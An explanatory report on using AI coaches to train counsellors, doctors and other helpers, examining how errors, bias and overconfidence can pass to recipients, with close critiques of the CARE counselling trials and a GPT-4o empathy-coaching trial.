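# When AI Trains the People Who Care for Others: How Errors, Bias and Overconfidence Pass from AI Coach to Helper to Recipient

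## How an AI coach reaches the person being helped

AI coaching of helpers is the use of artificial intelligence to train people whose work is looking after others, such as volunteer counsellors, crisis-line responders, medical students, surgeons, tutors and schoolteachers. The AI is now usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes text in reply to text. It reaches the patient or pupil only through the person it trains, who can pass on what they learn from it, right or wrong. In this report, the person in training is the helper, and the person they go on to serve is the recipient.

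### Why organisations use AI for training

AI is used to train helpers mainly because too few people are available to do it. The World Health Organization's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) reports that more than a billion people live with a mental health condition and that the median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 inhabitants. In the United States, leaders at nearly three-quarters of the centres that answer 988, the national suicide and crisis line, say they are short of staff, according to *988 Call Centers Report Staffing, Recruitment Challenges* (Psychiatric News, 2026). Training new helpers takes experienced helpers away from their own clients, so the shortage itself makes it harder to train more.

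Practice is also expensive. Medical schools hire actors to play patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that these "standardized patients" are realistic but slow and costly to recruit, train and keep. *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills* (Seripenah, Emery and colleagues, 2026) adds that student numbers are rising while teaching staff have less time. Having students play patients for one another is cheaper, but students rarely resemble the clients they will meet.

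Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, make the fullest argument for handing some of this to an AI. Live supervision seems to make trainees more competent, but it takes two professionals for every client, so hardly anyone does it. And the first few clients of a clinician who has just learned a treatment tend to do worse than later ones. Clinicians could make those early mistakes with a simulated patient instead. Three of the paper's five authors work at Google and a fourth works at ReflexAI, which has training tools of this sort, so most of the people making the case have a stake in it. Lawrence and colleagues concede that the field still needs evidence that such tools make clinicians more competent.

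### Practice partner, critic and prompter

As a practice partner, the AI acts as a simulated patient or client for the helper to talk to. The helper learns by repeating whatever seems to get a good reaction. Because nobody states the lesson, a wrong one is hard to spot. In an experiment with novice counsellors (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*), the AI patients reacted no differently to empathetic replies than to unempathetic ones, and trainees who only practised showed less empathy by the end.

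AI feedback comes after the helper has said something. In the system Louie and colleagues built, the AI points out what was good about a reply, explains what the goal should have been at that point and suggests a different wording. Because this feedback is written down, a supervisor could in principle read it and object.

An AI coach can make suggestions while the helper is talking with the recipient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. In some of them, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer in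 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% when doctors could not see it, though this difference could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with the tool's maker. If a doctor uses such a tool with a real patient, a bad suggestion can do harm within seconds, even if the doctor learns nothing from it.

### The chain from coach to recipient

A mistake reaches a recipient through training only if five things happen in order: the AI teaches something wrong, the helper adopts it, the helper keeps it, the helper uses it with a real recipient, and nobody catches it. A faulty coach therefore does not always lead to faulty care.

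Errors and biases both enter when the AI teaches the helper. An error might be an invented clinical detail in one practice session. A bias is a mistake that recurs in the same direction, such as a simulated patient that presents every depressed person as the same caricature. Louie and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-3.5, simply told to act depressed, talked about its feelings in formal, diagnostic language. A single error may matter little over many sessions, but practice makes a bias worse because each session reinforces the same mistake.

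Whether the helper adopts the mistake depends a good deal on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one could have seen it was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those twelve, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The experiment included far more errors than a decent product should make, and it tested advice given during a task rather than lessons beforehand. But the least experienced readers followed the machine furthest, and trainees are inexperienced by definition. General warnings may not protect them much. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers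 Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI but still reasoned worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

The mistake then reaches the recipient only if the helper keeps making it once the AI is gone. In some experiments, people kept repeating an AI's systematic errors after they stopped using it, which is called bias inheritance. A counsellor who has forgotten that a habit came from the AI won't know to drop it on learning that the software was faulty. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could later tell their own ideas from an AI's, and found that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.115, where 1 would be perfect).

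A habit learned from an AI coach reaches recipients only if it transfers, meaning that it carries over from training into real work. Lawrence and colleagues observe that what people learn in role-play transfers only weakly. This weakness, normally a complaint about training, affects bad lessons as much as good ones, so some of what a faulty coach teaches will not carry over to work with real people.

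Institutions are supposed to stop errors from passing from helper to recipient, but in counselling, at least, this safeguard is weak. Supervisors do not routinely watch recordings, according to *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*, a review of research on what trainees tell their supervisors. They rely on the trainee's account, and trainees commonly leave out their mistakes. A mistake learned from an AI is harder to catch than an ordinary one because the helper believes it is good practice, so even a candid trainee would not think to mention it.

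Both the AI and the helper can be overconfident. An AI that sounds confident may make helpers more likely to adopt its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A helper who leaves training overconfident has less reason to ask for a second opinion. This weakens the final check, which hides existing mistakes rather than adding new ones.

Recipients will find it hard to notice errors, bias or overconfidence that come from the AI. A caller to a crisis line talks to a person who trained with the AI weeks earlier, on a platform the caller has never heard of. The caller also has no other responder to compare that person with. Even when an AI drafts replies live, they appear under the helper's name.

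One of the main arguments for AI coaching, made by Lawrence and colleagues, is that it is less risky than a therapy chatbot because a human professional, bound by ethics codes and the law, stays in control. The comparison seems right, because a professional can refuse bad advice, while a vulnerable client alone with a chatbot has nobody to do this for them. But the professional is a safeguard only to the extent that their judgement came from somewhere other than the AI, because they use that judgement to catch the AI's mistakes.

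### One coach in a hundred places

Human trainers teach mistakes too. What an AI coach changes is how the mistakes are spread, and some invented arithmetic shows how.

Suppose a hundred training centres each have one human trainer, and each trainer independently has a 10% chance of teaching a particular mistake, such as offering advice before the caller has finished explaining. The expected number of centres teaching the mistake is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If a single AI coach with the same 10% chance of teaching the mistake replaces all hundred trainers, either every centre teaches the mistake or none does. The expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to 100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30.

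| Invented example | Hundred human trainers | One AI coach everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed centres | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that no centre is flawed | about 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that every centre is flawed | practically zero | 10% |
| Chance that two helpers from different centres both learned the mistake | 1% | 10% |

The harm is the same on average, and nine times out of ten the AI does better than the human trainers ever would. Recipients lose out in the bottom row. Someone who gets poor help may call again or try another service, and the next helper is very probably fine if human trainers taught the helpers, but will have learned the same mistake if the helpers share a flawed AI coach.

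Economists and computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can lower the quality of a group's decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what any member would otherwise use. In a pure monoculture, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors become perfectly correlated across institutions.

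Real cases fall between these two extremes. Human trainers read the same manuals, so their mistakes are not independent, and a language model does not say the same thing in every session. If the correlation between centres were 0.25 instead of 0 or 1, the standard deviation in the example would be about 15. Buying from several AI companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models agree with each other more than they agree with the truth, especially when they are large or come from the same company. The market is also narrow. Of the 15 studies of AI-played patients collected in *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 13 used OpenAI's GPT models.

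Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the dangers of a shared algorithm are smaller than critics suppose, partly because faults are easier to trace and remove in a single system. Much of their argument concerns hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed and a shared algorithm changes who misses out rather than how many. That reasoning does not apply to AI coaches, since nothing fixes the number of well-trained counsellors, but the point about finding faults does. Finding ten flawed trainers among a hundred requires examining all hundred and then retraining the ten, while a flaw in the AI can be found by examining one system, and the correction reaches every centre at once.

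So the shared coach could have a large advantage, provided that somebody tests it before helpers learn from it. The advantage shrinks once helpers have trained with it, because updating the software doesn't correct what they have already learned. Supervisors also often notice a mistake because one helper is doing something differently from the others, so a mistake that all the helpers make is harder to notice.

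### What counts as evidence

The best way to measure an AI coach's effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who trains with it. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference at the end is probably due to the coach. Researchers usually report this difference as an effect size (d), which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If one group averages 65, the other 60, and the spread is 10, then d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, caution that these thresholds were not developed for teaching.

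The trial's measures matter as much as its design. Self-efficacy is a helper's own rating of how well they can do the task, and it is easy to collect. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their performance. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a study in which people working with an AI scored about 3 points better but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A proxy measure is something easy to score that is used in place of what matters. For example, a trial might count open questions to measure good counselling, but a helper can ask plenty of them and still miss what the client is saying.

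Results come at three levels, and improvement at one does not guarantee improvement at the next. The first is a change in how the helper acts during training or straight after it. The second is lasting change, which shows only in a later test without the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about a thousand school pupils in which an AI maths tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but the pupils who used it then did 17% worse than the others in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and left no detectable deficit in the exam. In another trial, access to an AI improved later unaided scores.

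The highest level is the outcome for the recipient, such as whether the client felt better, the patient recovered or the pupil learned. Very few studies have measured this. Lai and colleagues reviewed 66 randomised trials of AI in the education of health students, with 4,911 participants. Five trials tested students again between a week and three months later, but none of the 66 measured how students behaved in real practice or what happened to patients. Seripenah and colleagues reviewed a broader set of 121 studies of digital communication training for doctors and medical students, and found six that measured behaviour in practice and one that measured outcomes for patients.

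## Novice counsellors who practised on a simulated patient

CARE is a training website where novice counsellors chat by text with simulated patients and can read AI feedback on what they wrote. Louie and colleagues built it at Stanford University and ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which trainees who practised without the feedback ended up showing less empathy. The experiment measured changes in how helpers behaved straight after training, the first of the three levels. The team also published the exact instructions it gave each simulated patient, so anyone can search them for the cause of the drop in empathy.

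### Writing a difficult patient

A language model told to play a patient tends to be too easy to counsel. Counsellors who tried one in *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) found it too articulate and too willing to accept help, whereas getting a real client to share can be "as challenging as pulling teeth". The researchers therefore asked 25 people with counselling experience to recreate a hard case they remembered. Each expert chatted with a simulated patient and commented in ordinary language on its replies. A language model turned the comments into general rules, such as responding to encouraging words with hesitation, which the patient then followed.

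The experts produced 123 rules, typically five per patient. GPT-4 played the patients, and about a fifth of its replies broke the rules or didn't fit normal conversation. The team added a step that turned each rule into yes-or-no questions, checked the draft reply against them and rewrote it if it failed. Counsellors who did not know which version they were reading then rated patients with rules as more authentic than patients without them, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale.

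The most common kind of rule, found in 19 of the 25 patients, was to show emotions in detail, with examples where needed. Many other rules were about how a patient holds back. Fourteen patients had a rule about mistrusting help at first, and 14 had one about keeping replies short. None of the themes the researchers found among the rules is about opening up when a counsellor shows understanding. The experts could easily miss this because they were judging whether each reply sounded like a real patient. A simulated patient can sound real in every reply and still be poor training, because what a trainee learns depends on how the replies change with what the trainee does.

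### Teaching a model to give feedback

*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* describes how Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024) built the feedback model that CARE uses. They asked senior psychotherapy supervisors, all with more than 20 years of experience, to comment on a transcript as they would for a novice. The supervisors usually began with praise, then went through the conversation line by line, naming the skill to work on wherever a line was weak. CARE's feedback, with its stated goals and suggested rewordings, follows the same pattern.

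The supervisors shaped this pattern, but GPT-4 drafted the examples from which the model learned, and two experienced mental health practitioners revised them. The examples cover 400 conversations between crowd workers who had only brief training in giving emotional support. In 61.1% of comparisons, experts preferred feedback that began as a GPT-4 draft to feedback that experts wrote from scratch, and in another 19.7% they had no strong preference. So the drafts probably did not lower the quality of the feedback, but the standard that CARE teaches comes partly from GPT-4.

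The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2, an open model from Meta, which means that they continued its training on these examples. A further step tried to get rid of its worst advice:

1. The model wrote several pieces of feedback on the same message.
2. The program put each suggested rewording into the conversation in place of the original message.
3. The model estimated how likely it was that the new message was appropriate.
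4. Further training pushed the model towards the feedback with the highest score and away from the feedback with the lowest.

Experts rated the worst 1% of the feedback 2.61 out of 5 before this step and 3.16 after it. The method is circular because the model scores its own suggestions, so it cannot remove faults it does not detect. Chaszczewicz and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of poor feedback remains, and they advise trainees to use their own judgement and discard bad suggestions. This is hard for novices, who are using the tool because they have not yet developed that judgement.

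The examples also lean heavily against giving advice. They mark suggestions as a weakness 1,159 times and as a strength 259 times, compared with 1,185 and 3,313 times for empathy. Beginners do tend to advise too early, so this may be a good lesson for most of them. But the model steers every trainee who uses it away from giving advice, whether or not they need it.

### Seventy-five minutes on Zoom

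The 94 trainees came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They lived in the United States or Britain, had some background in psychology, counselling, social work or nursing, and had less than a year of counselling experience. Their median age was 29.

Each trainee read a five-minute tutorial on counselling skills, then chatted with a simulated patient for 10 minutes as a pre-training test. Trainees were then randomly assigned to practise with a second patient for 20 minutes, either with or without access to AI feedback. Finally, they all chatted with a third patient for 10 minutes without feedback. The study had no comparison group without AI practice.

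Trainees saw a chat window and a short description of the patient, such as a young adult with family issues and low mood. Those in the feedback group could open comments on any message they had sent. One trainee asked a patient whether his parents had seen his efforts. The AI suggested asking him to say more about how he had been trying to show them, and the trainee thought this would make the patient think more.

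A program then labelled every message in the first and last chats. A trainee's empathy score was the share of their messages that showed strong empathy. Scores for questions and for reflections, which restate what the client has just said, were calculated the same way. For suggestions, the program counted messages whose advice needed improvement, so a decrease is good.

| Change from first to last chat, in percentage points | Practice alone | Practice with AI feedback | Difference between groups |
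|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (d = −0.52) | +5.4 (d = 0.23) | 15 (d = 0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (d = 0.18) | +3.7 (d = 0.32) | 2.3 (d = 0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (d = 0.12) | +6.6 (d = 0.36) | 4.1 (d = 0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (d = −0.39) | −5.5 (d = −0.28) | 0.4 (d = 0.02) |

The clear result is the gap in empathy. In a chat of 20 messages, 15 percentage points amounts to three more empathetic messages, which a client might well notice. Because the counsellors were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, the feedback very probably caused the gap.

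The gains in reflections and questions are less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. (The larger of the two is d = 0.39 in the paper's introduction but 0.36 in its results.) Neither skill differed reliably between the groups, so the gains can't be attributed to feedback. They may also be due to chance, since Louie and colleagues made 21 comparisons, and some differences will appear by luck among that many. They corrected for this using the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. The k-th result must generally have a p-value below 0.05 × k/21. Questions come sixth, with 0.018 against a limit of 0.014, and reflections come ninth, with 0.034 against a limit of 0.021, so neither should count as significant by the paper's own method. The fall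 in empathy, the gap between the groups and the fall in poor suggestions after practice alone all remain significant.

Bad advice decreased by almost the same amount in both groups, so feedback doesn't seem to explain that improvement. The trainees' self-assessments differed more. After the last chat, 48% of those who had practised without feedback said they had done well at giving suggestions, compared with 14% of those who had received it. Some in the group without feedback had responded to a patient's refusal by rewording the same suggestion.

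### More confident, less empathetic

Trainees also rated their self-efficacy before and after practising, on a scale from 0 to 7. Among those who practised alone, confidence in listening, restating, reflecting feelings and asking open questions rose by 0.36 points. Among those who received feedback, it rose by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

To measure calibration, the researchers ranked everyone by confidence and by performance and compared the two ranks. Before training, the practice-alone group ranked 11.6 percentiles lower on confidence in these skills than on performance. Afterwards, it ranked 5.7 percentiles higher on confidence than on performance. This looks like the overconfidence that Louie and colleagues warned in 2024 counsellors might develop from helping AI patients.

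However, ranks only compare people with one another, so a trainee can be overconfident by this measure while having a modest opinion of their own ability. The shift also did not differ reliably between the two groups (p = 0.191), so the experiment doesn't show that feedback protects against overconfidence. Still, it shows that growing confidence is no sign that practice is going well, which matters if a volunteer service lets trainees decide when they are ready for real callers.

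### Why empathy may have fallen

Louie and colleagues suggest that trainees learned from the patient's reactions. The patient was sceptical of advice, so trainees gave less of it. It reacted to empathy much as it would have to anything else, so trainees showed less empathy too.

The published instructions fit this account. The first and last patients are instructed to doubt suggestions, and the middle one to hesitate over suggested ways of coping. None of the three is instructed on how to respond to empathy. The patient for the 20 minutes of practice was a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to be reunited with his family. His instructions made him hostile, barely able to feel anything except anger and frustration, and inclined to ask the counsellor for guidance. A novice would therefore find little to empathise with and would constantly be prompted to offer solutions.

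Such a gap in a simulator could become a habit in a person. An empathetic sentence takes time to write, and several trainees felt rushed because the patients replied almost instantly. If the sentence makes no difference to the patient's replies, leaving it out is a sensible way to get through the chat. The trainee may then do the same with the next patient, even though no one has told them that empathy is unimportant.

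The data don't establish all of this. The paper offers the explanation in its discussion but doesn't report comparing how the patients replied to empathetic and unempathetic messages. It also offers another explanation, that the last patient, Jane, was harder to empathise with. Her instructions made her flat, untalkative and reluctant to open up, so trainees may have asked her more questions to get her talking and had fewer feelings to respond to.

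Every trainee met the same patients in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether practice alone lowered empathy scores or the switch to Jane did. If switching to Jane lowers anyone's score by 9.6 points, then practice alone did no harm and feedback raised empathy by 15 points. If switching to Jane makes no difference, then practice alone lowered empathy by 9.6 points and practice with feedback raised it by 5.4. The gap between the groups is the same in both cases, but the claim that practice alone did harm depends on which explanation is true.

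A group that had the first and last chats with no practice in between would have helped to settle this. Varying the order of the patients would also have helped.

Other research makes the first explanation more plausible. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, studied 64 practice chats in which a fellow student played the client and 74 in which an AI did. With the AI, 36% of what the novice counsellors wrote reflected or clarified facts, compared with 26% with a student. They also spent about half as much of the conversation steering it as they did with a student. The figures are rough, because different students took part in the two sets of chats and the AI model was old, but they suggest that trainees adapt to the partner they are given.

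*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a patient designed to fix the problem. After each message, a program scores the trainee's empathy on three components and their exploration, meaning open questions and other invitations to say more, with each score running from 0 to 2. It then adds the following to a running total, apart from a little random noise:

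0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration)

The patient is guarded until the total reaches 4.5 and shares the most sensitive material once it reaches 10. A trainee who shows no skill gains 0.03 per message and would need 150 messages to reach the first threshold. In 80 short sessions with 20 clinicians and trainees, this patient opened up as the conversation went on, while the openness of an ordinary AI patient with the same personality did not change. The flaw that Louie and colleagues suspect in their own patients therefore occurs in other simulated patients controlled only by a prompt.

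However, under this formula, a trainee who asks excellent questions but never shows empathy gains 1.23 points per message and hears everything after nine messages. In the test sessions, too, exploration accounted for nearly all of how much the patient opened up, and empathy for very little. The designers based the weights on about 2,000 hours of real therapy, so real clients may respond the same way. A trainee who learned only from this patient might still conclude that empathy is optional, though the study did not check what trainees learned.

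Louie and colleagues conclude that a responsive patient may be enough to put trainees off a bad strategy, but that trainees seem to need feedback to adopt a better one. Their experiment can't show that feedback is needed, because none of its patients rewarded the better strategy. To test this, researchers would have to compare trainees whose patient responds well to empathy with trainees whose patient doesn't, and give neither group feedback.

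### How far to trust the scores

The researchers used classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) instead of human experts to score the 94 trainees. Three experts labelled 370 messages from 10 of the trainees, and the researchers combined these with 409 messages from another source to tune and check the classifiers. The empathy classifier was right 81.3% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 79.3% of the time, so the program may be nearly as good as a person at judging empathy.

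The classifiers are weaker elsewhere. Their accuracy is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The classifiers scored 0.74 for empathy and 0.78 for questions, but only 0.56 for reflections, which is another reason not to rely on the reflections result.

Random mistakes by a classifier mostly hide real differences, so they wouldn't create a large gap in empathy, but a bias shared by the classifiers and the feedback model could. The team trained both on the same annotated conversations. If the annotations favour a particular way of sounding empathetic, the AI will teach trainees to write that way and the classifier will score it higher. The researchers found that trainees whose messages drew more strongly empathetic rewordings from the AI went on to score higher for empathy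 in the last chat. These trainees may have learned empathy, or they may have learned the phrasing. A blind rating of the last chats by people who had never seen the annotations would help to tell which.

Some trainees noticed that the feedback favoured one style of counselling. One said that it repeatedly recommended repeating the patient's feelings, and doubted that this was realistic. Another, whom the AI had corrected on six of seven messages, worried about turning into an "off the shelf counselor". A third, who had experience with substance use, objected to how the AI handled the veteran, who has two young children and a recent drug-related psychosis. The feedback kept recommending empathy, while this trainee would have been calling child protection. This criticism is serious because such feedback could teach novices to overlook a risk to children. This trainee knew enough to reject the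 feedback, but most novices probably don't, and 72% of all the trainees agreed that it was ready for use in training.

The share of empathetic messages is also a proxy. It treats each message separately, so it can't show whether the conversation as a whole helped, and a counsellor could raise the share by being sympathetic at the wrong moments.

The last chat took place minutes after the practice, with another simulated patient of the same kind. If trainees had learned that empathy did not help with these patients, they had good reason to keep acting on that lesson. They might behave differently with a person who showed relief at being understood. Nobody has shown that the benefit of feedback carries over to real people either. The experiment involved no real clients and no later test, so it does not show that the change was a habit.

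I would still take the drop in empathy seriously as a warning about practice without feedback.

 It costs little to add feedback or a human reviewer, and the risk of leaving them out falls on clients.

### Five weeks in a psychotherapy course

The team then tested CARE in a real course. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied 25 doctoral trainees in psychotherapy over five weeks. The students now spoke aloud with the simulated patients, and the course covered harder material, such as suicidal thoughts and clients who fall in love with their therapist. At least one new patient had the kind of rule that the earlier ones lacked. Katrina, who has suicidal thoughts, was designed to open up gradually if the therapist showed empathy and patience.

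The trial compared four activities for students to do after a practice conversation. Students either received AI feedback or did not, and they reflected either on the whole session or on particular things they had said. Those who reflected on particular replies with AI feedback compared each reply with the AI's alternative, considered how the patient might have responded to that alternative, and wrote a new version.

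In this micro-randomised trial, the software picked one of the four activities with equal probability each time a student finished a practice conversation. A typical student was randomised seven times, and the class completed 171 practices. The researchers could then estimate how much the average result straight after one activity differed from that after another, largely by comparing students with themselves. An ordinary trial would have assigned each student to one activity for the whole five weeks, leaving about six students per activity, far too few to learn much. However, the micro-randomised method measures only short-term effects. It can't show whether five weeks with CARE made anyone a better therapist, since every student used it.

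Students found AI feedback most useful when they also reflected on particular replies. They rated that combination 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without AI. Adding AI feedback to whole-session reflection barely changed the rating. Reflecting on particular replies without AI was rated slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

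In the next conversation, the share of students' messages with strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower after the activity they had rated highest than after the comparison activity. The share with poor suggestions was 1.7 points higher after AI feedback with whole-session reflection. Louie and colleagues suggest that students were trying out approaches that the classifiers don't measure. That is possible, but both results could also be due to chance, because they only just reach significance among a dozen comparisons. The trial's table prints identical figures for empathy and reflections, so at least one set must be wrong. This leaves the effect on empathy, the skill of most interest after the first experiment, unclear.

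The researchers were encouraged that students did not simply copy the AI. Students who received AI feedback revised 15 of the 17 replies they reconsidered, and in 10 of those 15 they blended the AI's wording with their own. Students without AI feedback revised 5 of 10. But the students with AI feedback had to write out how they would respond now, while the others could choose to keep their original reply. That difference alone would produce more revisions in the first group. Nobody rated whether the revised replies were better.

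A software fault weakens the comparison further. In nearly half of the cases where students should have reflected on the whole session, the questions did not always appear, and students completed this reflection after only 1 of 48 practices. The favourite activity was therefore mostly compared with doing nothing. The usefulness ratings also cover only 91 of the 171 practices.

The students' complaints may be more useful to a course organiser than the ratings. Seventeen of the 25 said that the AI gave unhelpful feedback, and 15 wanted its criteria to vary more from week to week. The model had learned to judge basic listening skills, and it kept judging them after the course moved on to repairing a damaged relationship with a client. Seventeen students also wanted the simulated patient to tell them how they had made it feel, information that the patients in the first experiment seem to have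 withheld.

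## AI feedback on empathy and how its gains are measured

CARE's trainees may have learned only the phrasing the software rewards, and the same doubt applies to a trial ten times as large. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort someone in trouble by text, and gave some of them an AI coach. They recruited members of the public through Prolific to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, so the results apply more to new volunteers than to trained counsellors.

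Each participant had three four-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played a person who had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, learned that a parent had cancer, or lost a parent. The researchers randomised the order of these scenarios and randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no training, two videos (92 seconds altogether) in which a human expert explained how to comfort a friend, an AI coach, or both the videos and the coach. They preregistered the trial, filing their analysis plan before collecting data so that they could not pick the most favourable analysis afterwards.

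The coach was also GPT-4o. After each of the first two conversations, it wrote about 120 words of feedback on what the participant had said, and the participant could ask it questions. It encouraged participants to invite the other person to say more, validate that person's emotions, and show understanding by paraphrasing what they said. It discouraged participants from giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves, or dismissing the other person's emotions.

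### What the coaching changed

GPT-4o scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on each of these six behaviours. The table shows how much more each trained group changed than the untrained group, in standard deviations. For the last three behaviours, a decrease is an improvement.

| Behaviour | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting the person to say more | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Validating emotions | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
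| Showing understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.22 | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

The coach improved all six behaviours. It did better than the videos on the three behaviours it encouraged, but a minute and a half of video reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did. A volunteer service that worries mainly about beginners rushing to give advice could start with the videos.

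The overall score adds up the three encouraged behaviours and subtracts the other three, so it runs from −12 to 12. The coach raised it by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues report this as 0.98 standard deviations, but it is only about 0.7 of the standard deviation of scores before training, which was 4.1 points. This is still a large gain for a session of about 20 minutes. The gain was uneven, with only 21.6% of coached participants improving by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those with no training.

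Participants who practised without any training did not change on any of the six behaviours, so the drop in empathy that Louie and colleagues saw after practice alone did not recur. This is consistent with both of their explanations for the drop. The order of scenarios varied, so a person who was hard to empathise with could not lower everyone's empathy in the last conversation. These simulated people also had instructions to behave as if they wanted to feel heard and understood, while the CARE patients had no such instructions.

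### Feeling empathy and showing it

Participants also filled in questionnaires about how empathetic they were, and rated themselves after each conversation. Neither predicted their scores well. The questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the overall score. About 87% of participants thought they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person's feelings, but GPT-4o rated only 9% that highly. For inviting the person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%.

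Kumar and colleagues call this the silent empathy effect, in which people feel for someone but do not know how to express it. If they are right, a service that selects volunteers by how caring they say they are will learn little about how those volunteers come across to callers. The effect would also explain why such brief coaching can work, since the coaching only has to teach people how to express what they already feel.

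But part of the gap arises because the two measures define empathy differently. Participants rated whether they had shown that they understood, whereas GPT-4o checked for paraphrasing. Someone who writes "that's awful, I went through the same thing with my dad" may reasonably believe they have shown understanding, yet would get little credit and could lose marks for talking about themselves. Most items in the longer questionnaire also measure whether people catch others' emotions, such as feeling pain in their own leg when a film character injures theirs, and a person can care a great deal without doing that. The trial shows that people's opinion of their own empathy does not predict GPT-4o's score, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to convey what they feel.

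### When the coach is also the examiner

GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participant and marked the result, using the same six criteria for coaching and marking. The researchers wrote characters who want what those criteria recommend. One of them, Emily, has lost her job. She is tired of friends telling her that she will soon find another and wants someone to acknowledge that it is tough. Many real people want the same, but some would rather have help working out how to pay the rent, and a helper trained this way could get full marks without giving them that help.

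*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides some checks on the scoring. Three communication experts rated 200 conversations, including 50 from a pilot of the coaching website. The researchers measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the pilot conversations, agreement between an AI and the experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 for five of the six behaviours, while agreement between a typical pair of experts ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. This comparison slightly favours the AI because its ratings were compared with the median of the three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's ratings. For the sixth behaviour, dismissing emotions, the AI's agreement with the experts was only 0.17, so the trial's result on that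 behaviour deserves less trust.

All three experts co-wrote that paper, and two also co-wrote the trial report. The published kappas come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not GPT-4o, though the paper reports that the two models performed similarly.

The experts' low agreement with the people receiving support is more worrying. In one set of conversations, the people with the problems had rated how the replies made them feel. On most of those questions, the experts' ratings agreed with the recipients' at a kappa of only about 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained raters. Both the recipients and the untrained raters may have been generous out of politeness. Still, an AI that agrees with experts may not agree with the person it is supposed to help.

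For the trial, the researchers showed 150 untrained people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the AI's scores differed by 10 points, people chose the higher-scored conversation 93% of the time. At 5 points they chose it 73% of the time, and at 1 point they did no better than chance (50%). Kumar and colleagues infer that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time. That looks slightly high, because the curve they fitted to the choices gives roughly 60% for the coach's 2.9-point effect and reaches 65% only at 5 points.

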